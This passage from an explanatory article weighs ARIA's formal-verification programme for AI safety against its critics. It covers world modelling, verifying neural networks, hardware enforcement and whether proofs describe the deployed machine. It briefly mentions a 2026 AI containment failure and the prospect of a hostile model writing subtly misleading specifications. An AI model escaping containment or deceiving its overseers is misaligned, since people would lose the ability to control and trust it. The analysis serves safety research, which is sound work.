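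Dickson is less fair in saying that advocates mostly want failure rates of zero, because Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly accept an upper bound on the probability of harm. Deriving a bound still requires a model, so this only weakens the objection.

Defenders also argue that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that a proof doesn't have to simulate every detail. Conservation of energy, for example, means that a freely swinging pendulum never rises above its starting height. Engineers can design machines around such laws, but nobody knows a similar law that limits what a person will do after talking to a chatbot. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as saying that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics changes. For a water pump or a lock, this seems a much smaller worry than a faulty sensor.

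The plan to replace neural networks is the most speculative. Tegmark described a small success in his talk. An automated tool extracted the method a neural network had learned for adding numbers and turned it into Python code, and the researchers then used Dafny to prove that the method works for all numbers. The tasks language models perform are much less well defined than addition, and Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI system may need to reach the level of AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into code.

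In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of the testing library Hypothesis argues that a model with even a few billion parameters is far too big to verify. Proofs that treat a model's numbers as exact are also unreliable, because computers round them. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for instance, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0. The speaker also doubts that code written by people or AI will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If so, developers who accept only verified code will lose customers to those who don't.

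The premise about hardware is therefore crucial, because only worldwide enforcement would stop people from running the more capable unverified systems. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this enforcement to drug regulation, with chips enforcing the rules automatically. But existing chips don't enforce such rules, and ARIA has already abandoned the assumption that dangerous dual-use AI might not become publicly available.

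### Which objections apply to the partial tools

| Objection | Full guarantee for an AI system | Partial tools |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can model the world precisely enough | Very serious | Serious for physical systems and decision models, minor for most software |
| Neural networks are too big to verify | Very serious | Minor, except for verified neural controllers |
| Nobody can specify all harms | Very serious | Limits each proof to the harms that people did specify |
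| Unverified AI systems exist elsewhere | Very serious | Serious for isolation, but a reason to harden targets |
| The proof may not describe the machine in use | Serious | Serious |
| The effort could go to better safety work | Serious | Serious |
| No program can decide a property such as safety for every possible program | Minor | Minor |

The last objection comes from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. The theorem is correct, but engineers don't have to verify every possible program. They can write programs that are easy to verify and reject any they can't find a proof for.

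Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a DNA synthesiser matches the one in its proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden changes. A match is easier to ensure with software, because a company can build a verified program from its published source code and run that copy. But a customer who uses an AI system over the internet can't see what the provider is running.

Ammann acknowledges the same problem and suggests adapting methods from supply-chain security and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a statement without seeing the private information behind it. Until such methods work at this scale, outsiders would often need access for inspections, which Dickson expects AI laboratories to refuse.

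The objection about effort comes from the Hypothesis maintainer, who likes verified software but says it can't substitute for working directly on AI safety. In the maintainer's view, building a world model and a verifier mostly shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. The maintainer would prefer researchers to spend the time on threat modelling, working out what could go wrong and why. A good formal project has to do this anyway, so the two are partly complementary. But money is limited, and the 2026 incidents suggest that better monitoring can sometimes achieve more in less time.

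In August 2026, soon after a containment failure, OpenAI announced plans for stronger isolation, continuous testing against simulated attacks, more monitoring and further work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). Its summary doesn't mention formal proofs, although a company in that position should be one of the most interested customers for verified isolation. ARIA's teams therefore still have to show that their components are practical enough to use.

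The two sides disagree less about the partial tools than their titles suggest. Dickson recommends continuing to verify code because AI systems may soon run power plants and water treatment works. Dalrymple said in 2025 that hardening critical systems is "part of protecting the public from AI risks". They still disagree about whether this work is a step towards proving AI systems safe or a useful contribution that will stop well short of that.

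### Questions that ARIA's thesis leaves open

Ammann's thesis admits that the programme's benefits depend partly on how well-behaved AI systems are. ARIA's claim that speed doesn't require trust applies to proofs, but people also want AI to draft specifications, suggest assumptions and point out what an auditor should read. A hostile model could do all of this in a subtly misleading way. Ammann therefore asks whether people should assume that the most capable models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

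If AI models don't write specifications honestly, people would have to write or check far more of them themselves and would lose much of the expected gain in speed. The remaining proofs would still be valid, so the tools would lose value gradually. This is an advantage over safety methods that fail completely when a model is deceptive, but formal methods still benefit from progress in alignment.

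The thesis also leaves open how quickly the tools can move beyond cybersecurity, and whether that will justify another call for applications in 2027. Another open question is how verified components can reach real users without weakening the assurance that makes them valuable. For example, a customer might ask for a feature that the specification doesn't cover, or connect the component to an unverified service. Much can depend on one such connection, as the example of OpenAI's package manager shows.
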